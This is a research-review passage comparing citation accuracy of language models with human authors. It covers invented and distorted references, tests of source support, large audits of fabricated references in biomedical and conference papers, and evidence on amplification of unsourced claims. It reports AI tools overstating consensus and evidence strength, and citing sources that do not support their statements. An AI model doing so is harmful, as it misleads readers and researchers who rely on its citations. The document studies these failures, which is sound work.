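The best current systems probably invent far fewer references than the famous 2023 figures suggest, though the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show that the problem persisted in mid-2026.

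### Distorted memories and human slips

Most of the newer models distort references more often than they invent them. GPT-5.3 gave 42 distorted references and 27 invented ones, and ChatGPT-5 gave about six times as many distorted as invented. Niimi found 68 distorted and 17 invented references from GPT-4.1. Grok-4 is an exception, with twice as many invented references as distorted ones.

The pattern of mistakes suggests that models reconstruct references from partial memories. Bernstein and colleagues found that the PubMed number was wrong in 37% of ChatGPT-5's references and the year in only 7%. Titles were often cut short or combined two similar studies, and when the journal was wrong, the volume and pages usually were too. Even among the articles that Walters and Wilder could not find, 98% were attributed to real journals.

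The clearest evidence comes from asking models for references to real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for full references, with search on. Only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Some of the others had one wrong detail, while some had the wrong authors, title and venue, as if the model had substituted another paper. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models relied on memory even though they could search. Poor search indexing of the newest papers may also have contributed, and the researchers use it to explain a further drop between papers from 2025 and 2026.

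People usually copy a reference from the work itself or from someone else's reference list rather than write it from memory, so their errors tend to be mistyped page numbers or copied misprints. A reader can generally still find the work. When a model merges two titles, the reader may not be able to tell which paper the reference came from, or whether it came from a real paper at all.

Xu and colleagues came closest to comparing people and models directly. In their title test, 0.4% of references in published papers failed, mostly because of typing and scanning errors, compared with 50.3% of references from models. The comparison is unfair to the models, which had to give a set number of references, often without search, while the human authors could look everything up. None of these studies asked people to write ten references from memory. Most people would probably do very badly, but they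 would know they were guessing.

A fake reference from a chatbot is less likely than a human misprint to recur in the same form, unless somebody publishes it and others copy it. One wrong page number appeared 78 times in the physics citations that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. When Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the same prompts repeatedly, about 77% of its invented titles were distinct, compared with 42% of its real ones.

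## Tests of whether cited sources support what models say

A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. Evaluators look for these quotation errors in models by opening the sources an answer cites and checking whether they contain what the model wrote.

A statement can pass a test of whether its cited source supports it and still be false. The studies of human authors have the same limit, so it shouldn't bias a comparison between people and models. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose as a separate question.

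### Scoring support

An evaluator splits an answer into statements, pairs each with the source it cites, and has a person or another model grade how well the source supports the statement. A common scale is full, partial or no support. In an example from *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024), a model answers a question about the most humid place in Australia. The cited page confirms that the place is Macquarie Island but doesn't confirm the rest of the model's sentence, so the support is partial. Some evaluators count partial support as a success and others count it as a failure.

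Evaluators also divide by different totals. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that answers scientific questions from a database of papers, uses two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that have a supporting one. Citation precision is, roughly, the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose an answer makes ten statements that need a source. It cites one source for each of eight statements, and six of those sources support them. Its recall is 60% (six of ten) and its precision is 75% (six of eight). Studies of human authors ignore statements without a citation, so their results should be compared with precision. They would report an error rate of 25% for this answer.

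Other evaluations report the share of answers in which every statement is supported, which is usually much lower than the share of individual statements that are supported. One is SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' (2025) automated test of medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results for seven models: the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer with five statements has an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. The 50% to 90% figure therefore isn't comparable with the 16.9% error rate for medical authors, which counts individual quotations.

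### Answers to medical questions

Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, used a method similar to that of the human studies, because clinicians judged each citation. In 2024, research teams built systems to answer 40 questions that members of the public often ask the US National Library of Medicine. The systems mostly searched a collection of medical abstracts and passed the results to a model such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.1. At least three clinicians then voted on whether each cited abstract supported its statement.

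Of 8,111 citations, 5,489 (67.7%) supported the statement. The rest included abstracts that contradicted it, abstracts on the right topic that neither confirmed nor contradicted it, and irrelevant abstracts. The clinicians agreed less about the abstracts that were only on topic. On average, 60% of them chose the winning label for these, compared with 82% for abstracts that gave support. A paper's full text may also support a statement that its abstract doesn't mention, but a system that had seen only the abstract would have had to guess that.

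Models seem to do worse when they cite from memory. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 questions and requested citations in seven formats. The team used a small model, trained for this task, to check each statement against the title and abstract of the cited paper. In five ordinary citation styles, such as APA and Vancouver, 43% to 56% of the citations that matched a real paper did not even partially support the statement. GPT-5 made several times as many claims as GPT-4o but had about the same error rate.

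The results were far worse with a prompt for PubMed numbers only, where 96% of GPT-4o's citations and 86% of GPT-5's failed. For one claim about skin moisturisers, GPT-5 cited a paper on laparoscopic imaging. Every number led to a real paper, so checking only whether the cited papers existed would have missed all of these failures.

Newer models that can search still give wrong identifiers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews on cardiology topics with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the problems were outright fabrications. In 77%, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article.

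A reference can have the title of a paper that supports the claim and the PubMed number of one that doesn't, so the study's results don't show that models cite real papers for claims the papers never made, as Yesil Science says they do. A reader who searched for the title would find the right paper, though one who followed the number would reach the wrong one. The study therefore measures something closer to a wrong page number than to a quotation error.

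### Search tools and long reports

AI search tools often misattributed news in early 2025. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which these tools were wrong over 60% of the time when they cited news. The test examined whether the tools attributed news articles correctly, so it doesn't measure how often a correctly identified article supports what the tool wrote.

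Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether cited sources support the claims in longer reports. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, and asked for reports with links. Software paired each sentence with its link, fetched the page and checked whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

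For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic. But the share of cases in which the pages supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, so an on-topic page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

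The scoring is stricter than that of the human studies. The software applies a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that has no link of its own. A four-sentence paragraph with one link at the end scores 25% if the linked page supports only the last sentence. Someone checking a journal article might well apply the citation to the last sentence alone and count no error. The judge also failed any statement whose support was uncertain.

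Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on tool use for two of the models. With at most two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's statements and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, while the share of working and relevant links barely changed. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but a report based on more searches is probably also longer and more detailed, which gives the model more chances to make errors and the software more sentences to attach to each link. The figures for two uses may also rest on few citations.

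*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), a small medical study, found a similar decline within a single document. Two systems searched the web and drafted an update to a German guideline on a group of blood cancers. In the draft by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, 11 of the 13 trial results in the first half were correct, but only 5 of the 13 in the second half were. These 26 results are too few to measure the decline precisely. When the team asked models about one named trial at a time, the best scored 99.2%, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly in combining sources.

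Research on the internal workings of models suggests how a good source can end up cited for a statement it doesn't support. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss (2026) on a model that had retrieved documents to cite. In that model, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model might therefore write a sentence from memory and then add a link to a retrieved page on the same subject.

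### How reliable the judges are

Most of these evaluations use models as judges because reading thousands of sources by hand takes too long. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 81% and 75%.

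People disagree with one another about as often. Jin and colleagues had three annotators with biomedical training compare 100 claims with abstracts. When the team reduced the grades to support, contradiction or neither, each annotator matched the final consensus on only 73 to 78 of the claims. Differences of a few percentage points between evaluations that use different judges therefore mean very little.

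### Accurate quotations and distorted summaries

A model can quote a paper word for word and still misrepresent it. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The tools were OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM. For each paper, each tool had to fill in a database row and add a supporting quotation with its page number.

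All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude appeared word for word in the papers they cited, and only three had the wrong page. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. It copied the other 94 exactly but gave the wrong page for 52 of them.

The tools were much worse at judging how a paper used the term. According to an earlier human review, 84 of the papers mentioned the plume only in passing. Codex classed 79% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. A literature review based on these databases would greatly overstate the amount of research on the plume. The tools were scored against one team's judgement, so some of the disagreements may be reasonable.

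The tools also wrote a synthesis of the papers, under instructions not to describe anything as a consensus unless the papers showed one. All three still described agreement in the literature with more confidence than the papers justified, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". NotebookLM, which was supposed to answer only from the documents it had, used only two direct quotations and got both wrong. It misattributed one to a 2024 paper, when the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

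Another error came from the papers themselves. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the papers do, but in the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism, the warm air is dry and lies above a moist layer. A test of whether the cited papers support the sentence could still mark it as correct.

Knauer and colleagues found overstatement in medicine too. In August 2025, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high to predict how the guideline would change, then compared their drafts with the official October revision. Cancer specialists counted 36 errors in Gemini's draft and 62 in o4-mini-high's. Both drafts described modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini's often presented early trial results as grounds for a new standard treatment. The drafts also predicted that one drug combination would replace another, but the guideline committee listed the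 two as alternatives. The errors in o4-mini-high's draft included 15 cases of data from the wrong study and 12 studies that did not exist.

These counts show what to look for in a model's draft, but they don't show that people would have made fewer errors. Nobody checked the committee's revision for overstatement, because it served as the answer key. The team also used the same two models to audit 28 recently updated human-written guidelines, checked the results by hand, and found several clinically relevant mistakes, including an invalid scoring formula.

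*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared sentences in which people had cited another paper with replacements written by GPT-5.1. Three annotators labelled both versions, and all three found that the model's sentences more often cited a paper as support and less often contrasted with it. According to one model used as a judge, supporting sentences rose from 34% to 56% and contrasting ones fell from 35% to 19%. Citing a paper more favourably isn't necessarily a quotation error. But Greenberg's study of beta amyloid showed how a belief gains unearned authority when authors neglect critical evidence, and a model that replaces contrasting citations with supporting ones would tend to have the same effect.

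### The same judges for people and models

In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) compared 2023 chatbots' answers to 25 background questions from medical reviews with the answers the human reviewers had written. They found few factual errors in the chatbots' answers, though the chatbots often could not produce verifiable citations. Because this kind of comparison uses the human text as the answer key, it can't measure human error, and a chatbot could have lost marks for giving the right answer where the reviewers were wrong.

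Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, used their system, PaperQA2, to write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia articles. PaperQA2 searches for papers, summarises and ranks the relevant passages, and writes an answer from the best ones. The same experts graded statements from both sets of articles without knowing which set each statement came from.

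Sources failed to support about 14% of the cited statements in the system's articles and 29% of those in Wikipedia's. The system also left fewer statements without any citation, 3.5% compared with 13.6%. The team sorted the unsupported statements by cause. In 12 of the system's statements and 26 of Wikipedia's, the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them. Another 10 of the system's and 16 of Wikipedia's were probably right but had the wrong citation, and that difference could be due to chance.

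This is good evidence that a model with the right tools can cite more accurately than some people do. But the team tested its own system and graded only 340 usable statements. Wikipedia is also a fairly low standard, because volunteers write it over many years and later edits can separate a sentence from its source. The result doesn't show that PaperQA2 would cite more accurately than researchers do in journal articles, and ordinary chatbots don't work the way it does.

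People did better than language models in another comparison where the same assessors judged both. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people and by ChatGPT. A professor and a recent master's graduate each summarised 15 highly cited papers, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. Two assessors checked whether each claim in a summary appeared in the paper. One found no errors in 83% of the human summaries and 64% of ChatGPT's. The other, who was stricter, found no errors in 73% and 36%.

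The gap in errors may be smaller than it looks. ChatGPT's summaries were longer and commented far more often on a study's quality and its place in the literature. The assessors counted wrong comments as errors, so ChatGPT had more opportunities to make them. The masking also failed for the stricter assessor, who correctly guessed whether a summary was written by a person or ChatGPT in 71 of 75 cases. For the other assessor, the difference in errors was not statistically significant. Because the published percentages combine the three versions of ChatGPT, they may reflect 2023 models more than GPT-5.

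Jin and colleagues also ran their verifier on human writing. They extracted about 57,000 statements, each with a single citation, from 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. The verifier found at least partial support for 54.2% of the statements, including full support for 24.4%, and rejected the other 45.8%. One of the rejected statements was that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

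The same verifier rejected 46% of citations in human guidelines and 43% to 56% of those from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models' figure leaves out citations that matched no paper in PubMed, which were between 17% and 55% of the total in the ordinary styles. If those counted as failures, the models would do clearly worse than the guidelines. The texts were also produced differently, since committees of specialists write guidelines over months, while the models answered questions from the public in one attempt.

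Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations were as accurate as those of experts, who spent almost an hour on each answer and used no models. On the questions the experts also answered, versions of OpenScholar scored between 38 and 55 out of 100 on an automatic measure that combines recall and precision. If the experts scored about the same, the measure must have given low scores to a lot of careful human work.

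### Comparing the error rates

The table gives error rates for people and models, including Baethge and Jergas's estimate for people. It shows both results where a study had two assessors.

| Study | Type of text | Unit | What counts as an error | Judge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Medical journal articles | Quotation | Any major or minor error | Human checkers | 16.9% | – |
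| Gupta and colleagues | Medical answers, mostly with search | Citation | Abstract does not support the statement | Clinicians | – | 32% |
| Wu and colleagues | Medical answers by GPT-4o with search | Statement | Sources do not support it | Model | – | About 30% |
| Jin and colleagues | Guidelines (people); medical answers from memory (models) | Citation of a real paper | Abstract gives no support, not even partial | Model | 46% | 43–56% |
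| Onweller and colleagues | Web research reports by 11 proprietary models | Sentence and its link | Page does not clearly support the facts | Model | – | 23–61% |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Encyclopedia articles on genes | Statement with a citation | Source does not support it | Experts | 29% | 14% |
| Colder Carras and colleagues | Short summaries of single papers | Whole summary | At least one error | Two assessors | 17%, 27% | 36%, 64% |

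Only the studies of gene articles and paper summaries had the same people grade model and human writing of the same kind. The model did better than the humans in the first study and worse in the second, but the systems and the human writers were very different. The first compared PaperQA2, a specialised tool, with articles by volunteers, while the second compared a general chatbot with two researchers who each had a single paper to read. Together, the studies suggest that a well-designed search system can beat casual human writing, and that a chatbot, at least an older one, misreports a paper more often than a careful reader does. Neither study tested how current models compare with researchers writing journal articles.

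Among the studies without a human comparison group, Gupta and colleagues' is the most comparable to the 16.9% error rate for medical authors, because people with medical training judged individual citations. Its error rate of 32% is about twice as high, so the 2024 systems were probably less accurate than the average medical author. But the clinicians were checking abstracts, which would make some sound citations look unsupported. The 32% rate is also within the 5% to 46% range that Baethge and Jergas would expect from another sample of human authors.

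The rates from model judges are much harder to compare with the human estimate. Jin and colleagues' verifier, for example, rejected 46% of the citations in human-written guidelines, whereas human checkers find major errors in only about 8% of medical quotations. The major-error rate is the better comparison because the verifier accepted partial support. Part of the gap must come from the verifier, which read only abstracts. Two annotators checked 100 guideline citations that it had flagged as contradicting their source and confirmed only 32.

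As a rough correction, suppose that 8% of the guidelines' citations have major errors and that the verifier catches them all. To reject 46% in total, it must also reject about 41% of the sound citations. If it is equally accurate on the models' citations, its 43% to 56% corresponds to a true error rate of between 3% and 25%. This ranges from less than half the human rate to about three times as much, and excludes every reference that matched no paper.

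## Audits of non-existent references in published papers

Authors can check the references a chatbot gives them, so the error rates of models don't show how many non-existent references get published. Several teams have looked for them in published papers and in preprints, which are posted online before peer review. The two largest audits, from May 2026, both found that non-existent references have become much more common since 2023, but the rates they report for biomedical papers differ by a factor of about twenty.

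### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Software looked up each reference by title, leaving out the 18.2% that had none. It first searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small spelling differences and missing subtitles, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Some titles had been unreadable because software had split the reference in the wrong place, and extracting these again lowered the share to 1.54%.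 Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or at least three mentions of its title. A fake that three papers had already cited would therefore count as real.

Some of the references that remained were real works missing from every database. Zhao and colleagues didn't try to sort these from the fakes one by one. Instead, they measured how far the unmatched share had risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used the excess as their estimate of references that models had made up. The study's *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the regression, which in simplified form is

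P(unmatched) = v + ε_t.

Here v is the usual unmatched rate for the journal or conference that the reference names, and ε_t is the excess in month t, with November 2022 set to zero. Including v prevents a shift towards citing poorly indexed journals from being mistaken for a rise in fake references. Multiplying ε_t by the number of references in month t gives the estimated number of non-existent ones.

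| Collection | Main subjects | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated non-existent references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, life sciences | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has the highest rate of non-existent references but a low count because few of its references were suitable for checking. Dividing the count by the rate gives about 40,000 checkable references for the month, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv. The PubMed Central count is nearly two thirds of the total, and the team seems to have scaled it up from the 10% sample.

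Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections for all of 2025. They had no data after August, so they extended an exponential curve to the end of the year. The estimate is therefore precise to far fewer than six digits.

The method assumes that, without models, the share of real references that go unmatched would have stayed at its 2022 level. A growing habit of citing very new or obscure works would break that assumption. To test it, the team predicted the fake share of unmatched references as ε/(ε + u), where u is the 2022 unmatched rate and ε is the excess over it. With a hypothetical u of 0.3%, arXiv's excess of 0.39% would make 57% of its unmatched references fake. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the shares they judged non-existent broadly agreed with the predictions. A sample of 100 has a margin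 of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out the possibility that most of the excess is real works.

The fake references are spread thinly across papers, and outside SSRN, a few papers with mostly fake references can't account for the increase. The share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by between 1.4 and 7.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share with at least half unmatched rose by less than 0.2 points in every collection except SSRN, where it rose by 2.0 points.

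### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software compared the database record for each reference's identifier with the details the paper gave. If the two didn't match and no search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar found the cited title, the team counted the reference as fabricated. If the title existed, they treated the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

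An audit of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in three years. The twelvefold increase reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) is in the number of fabricated references per paper.

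This audit also found that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers. The worst example was a 2025 article on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference was on the article's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

### Why the two audits disagree

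Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many non-existent references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of the same archive. The rate is about one in 370 references in Zhao and colleagues' study, compared with one in 24,000 in Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* study.

Timing explains part of the gap, since many of the references in the *Lancet* audit came from papers published before the steep rise. For papers from the last quarter of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about one in 7,700 references, still roughly a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found.

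Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the references that the *Lancet* audit left out. It checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 28.5 million, or 23% of the total. A non-existent article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will usually have no identifier unless a person or software has attached another article's. Most of the fake references are therefore likely to be among those excluded.

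Topaz and colleagues also tried hard to avoid false accusations. Their system's precision was 91%, so about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. A system could have that precision and still miss 90% of fabricated references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not estimate the system's recall, the share of all fabricated references that it detected.

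The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, made up of specific references that editors can look up and correct. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better estimate of the total, but it doesn't show which references are fake. It may also be too low, because the method accepts any reference with a real title, even if the authors are invented. Zhao and colleagues think such cases are relatively few. A smaller audit by Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a real title in 17 of 30 fabricated references, but it focused on references with suspicious author lists and so was likely to find many of this kind.

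An audit without a baseline can easily overcount fabricated references by a wide margin. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. İlter withdrew the figure in November. The software that extracted text from the PDFs had joined identifiers to the words after them and treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was fabricated. When İlter read the authors' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

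İlter's rate is lower than the 0.39% for arXiv as a whole, but İlter counted only references that a manual search showed to be fabricated. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers, so another sample of 50 papers could easily give a very different rate. Extraction errors affect Zhao and colleagues' estimate less because errors that occur at the same rate before and after 2022 cancel out.

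### Conference papers

Computer science conferences publish papers within months, and researchers in the field took up language models early. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and the team checked the flagged references by hand. They confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, the share was 3.7% overall and 3.3% in the main programme, so lenient reviewing in workshops can't explain the rise.

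Xu and colleagues found a smaller increase at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. Their count includes some references to real works that give badly wrong titles. In computing education, Denny and colleagues found no fabricated references in papers from 2021 to 2024. At the field's largest symposium, they found 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

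Results for a single conference can differ as much as those of the two large audits. One analysis found fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. That was 1.1% of papers, according to a statement by the conference's board discussed in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that about one in twenty papers had at least two, but they also counted real works cited with largely wrong author lists. Their system searched the web for every reference it couldn't match.

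### What moderation and peer review let through

Ansari (2026) points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that three to five experts had reviewed each of the 53 NeurIPS papers. It isn't surprising that they missed the fake references. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' audit had 39 references, and one fake among them is hard to notice, particularly if it names researchers the reviewer knows. Of 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Checking also takes time. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 flagged references.

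ACL (2026) says that reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references and that the organisers rejected those submissions. The organisers then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers and, after experts confirmed the results, rejected more than 100 that still cited non-existent work.

Sakai and colleagues found that software flagged at least one reference in 30.3% of the submissions that authors had made public in the review round that fed into ACL 2025, compared with 17.7% of the papers published at the conference. This suggests that peer review filters out some papers with fake references, perhaps because carelessly written papers have other faults. The evidence is weak because only 16% of submissions were public and nine in ten of the flagged published papers had no confirmed fake reference.

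Zhao and colleagues measured how many non-existent references get past two kinds of control. The first is moderation at arXiv, where moderators and automated tools screen submissions for suitability but don't review them fully or routinely check references. The team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were non-existent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to it were still posted on the site.

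The second is journal publication. The team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The estimate excludes preprints that no journal published, so peer review as a whole may stop more than the remaining 14.7%.

Multiplying the two percentages would not give the chance that a fake reference passes both controls, because the percentages come from different preprint servers and different groups of papers.

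More selective journals offer limited protection against non-existent references. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had clearly lower rates and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern. Corrections are also rare. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

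### How much of the rise comes from models

The timing points to language models as the cause. In both large audits, the rate of non-existent references was roughly flat at first and rose most steeply from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the rise lagged ChatGPT's release because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear within days and their rates rose most steeply at the same time. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that the cause was the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references automatically, but neither audit tests this.

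Non-existent references are also more common where authors use language models more. Zhao and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on a sample of arXiv abstracts. Across subfields, estimated AI use and the rate of non-existent references had a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers showed the same tendency. The detector makes mistakes, and an author who uses a model to polish an abstract may not use one to find references. Fields could also differ in carelessness, which could account for some of the correlation.

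Authors listed in the non-existent references matched real researchers less often than those in ordinary references, but the ones who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors listed in comparable real references. The usual author order, in which the last is often the most senior, was also weaker. A language model that combines familiar names, whether or not those people work together, would produce this pattern. As a result, prominent researchers are getting credit for work they never did, a misattribution that typing errors rarely cause.

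Topaz and colleagues mention other possible causes: deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, they found 11 papers from 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. A paper mill may also use a language model. Sakai and colleagues add that Google Scholar lists some non-existent works, so an author can cite one without using AI.

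Human error also produces untraceable references. In Xu and colleagues' data, close to 0.9% of papers already had an invalid reference before ChatGPT existed. If that rate had continued, it would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025, and models could be responsible for at most the rest.

Zhao and colleagues already subtracted this background from their estimate. People could have caused the excess only if they had become much more careless or dishonest in four different collections at about the same time. Models are a far more likely cause of most of it, given how often they make up references in tests. But this conclusion applies only to the total. Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither large audit shows that a model produced any particular reference.

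Inexperienced authors seem to account for a disproportionate share of the rise. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained non-existent references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors in a comparison group of similar papers without such references. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about equally often. Zhao and colleagues worry that models have greatly increased the output of the authors most likely to let fake references through. If so, the number of fakes could grow even if each model's error rate fell.

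### Compared with ordinary misquotation

Non-existent references are still much rarer than misquotations of real sources. In PubMed Central, the excess was 0.27% of references in August 2025. Baethge and Jergas estimate the rate of major quotation errors in medical journals at 8.0%, which is about 30 times as high. The two rates have slightly different units, but that can't account for a gap this large.

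The *Lancet* letter gives a figure of about one in four references in medical articles containing errors, which makes the contrast even larger. This is close to Jergas and Baethge's 2015 estimate, which they have since revised downwards.

People have also spread non-existent references on a similar scale without using models. Elsevier's made-up article by Van der Geer appeared in just under 0.5% of the papers in one series of conference proceedings, while the *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in 0.36% of papers in early 2026. The earlier cases came from one forgotten template, and Elsevier could close the series, whereas the recent fakes are nearly all different and come from thousands of authors.

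A fake reference is in one way less dangerous than a misquotation, because a reader who searches for the work will usually find within a minute that it doesn't exist, while finding a misquotation requires reading the source. Zhao and colleagues think that real references that don't support the claim are the more common problem. Neither large audit can detect these. If a model attached a real but irrelevant article to a phantom statistic, both audits would count the reference as valid.

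## Evidence on whether models amplify unsourced claims

The audits count new fabrications, nearly all of which differ from one another, so they don't show whether models also spread existing false claims. Evidence on that comes from a few well-documented cases, simulations, and audits of AI search tools, and little of it includes a comparison case without models.

### What to compare with

Language models could increase the number of times a phantom statistic is repeated. Suppose N people are writing something in which the statistic would be useful. If a share s of them would repeat it with a chatbot and a share s₀ would repeat it without one, models add N × (s − s₀) copies. This number is negative if chatbots prevent more repetitions than they cause. Tests of models give some idea of s, but estimating s₀ requires writers who work without a chatbot, ideally chosen at random.

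A claim can also come to seem more authoritative without spreading further, for instance if a chatbot supplies a formal reference for a figure that people used to repeat without one. Researchers could measure this by showing some readers the claim in a chatbot's answer and others the same claim on an ordinary web page, then asking how strongly they believe it.

Many systems may also make the same mistake. If they do, a reader who checks one chatbot against another will find that they agree, even if each is wrong less often than a person. The relevant comparison is between how often chatbots share a mistake and how often people who answer separately do.

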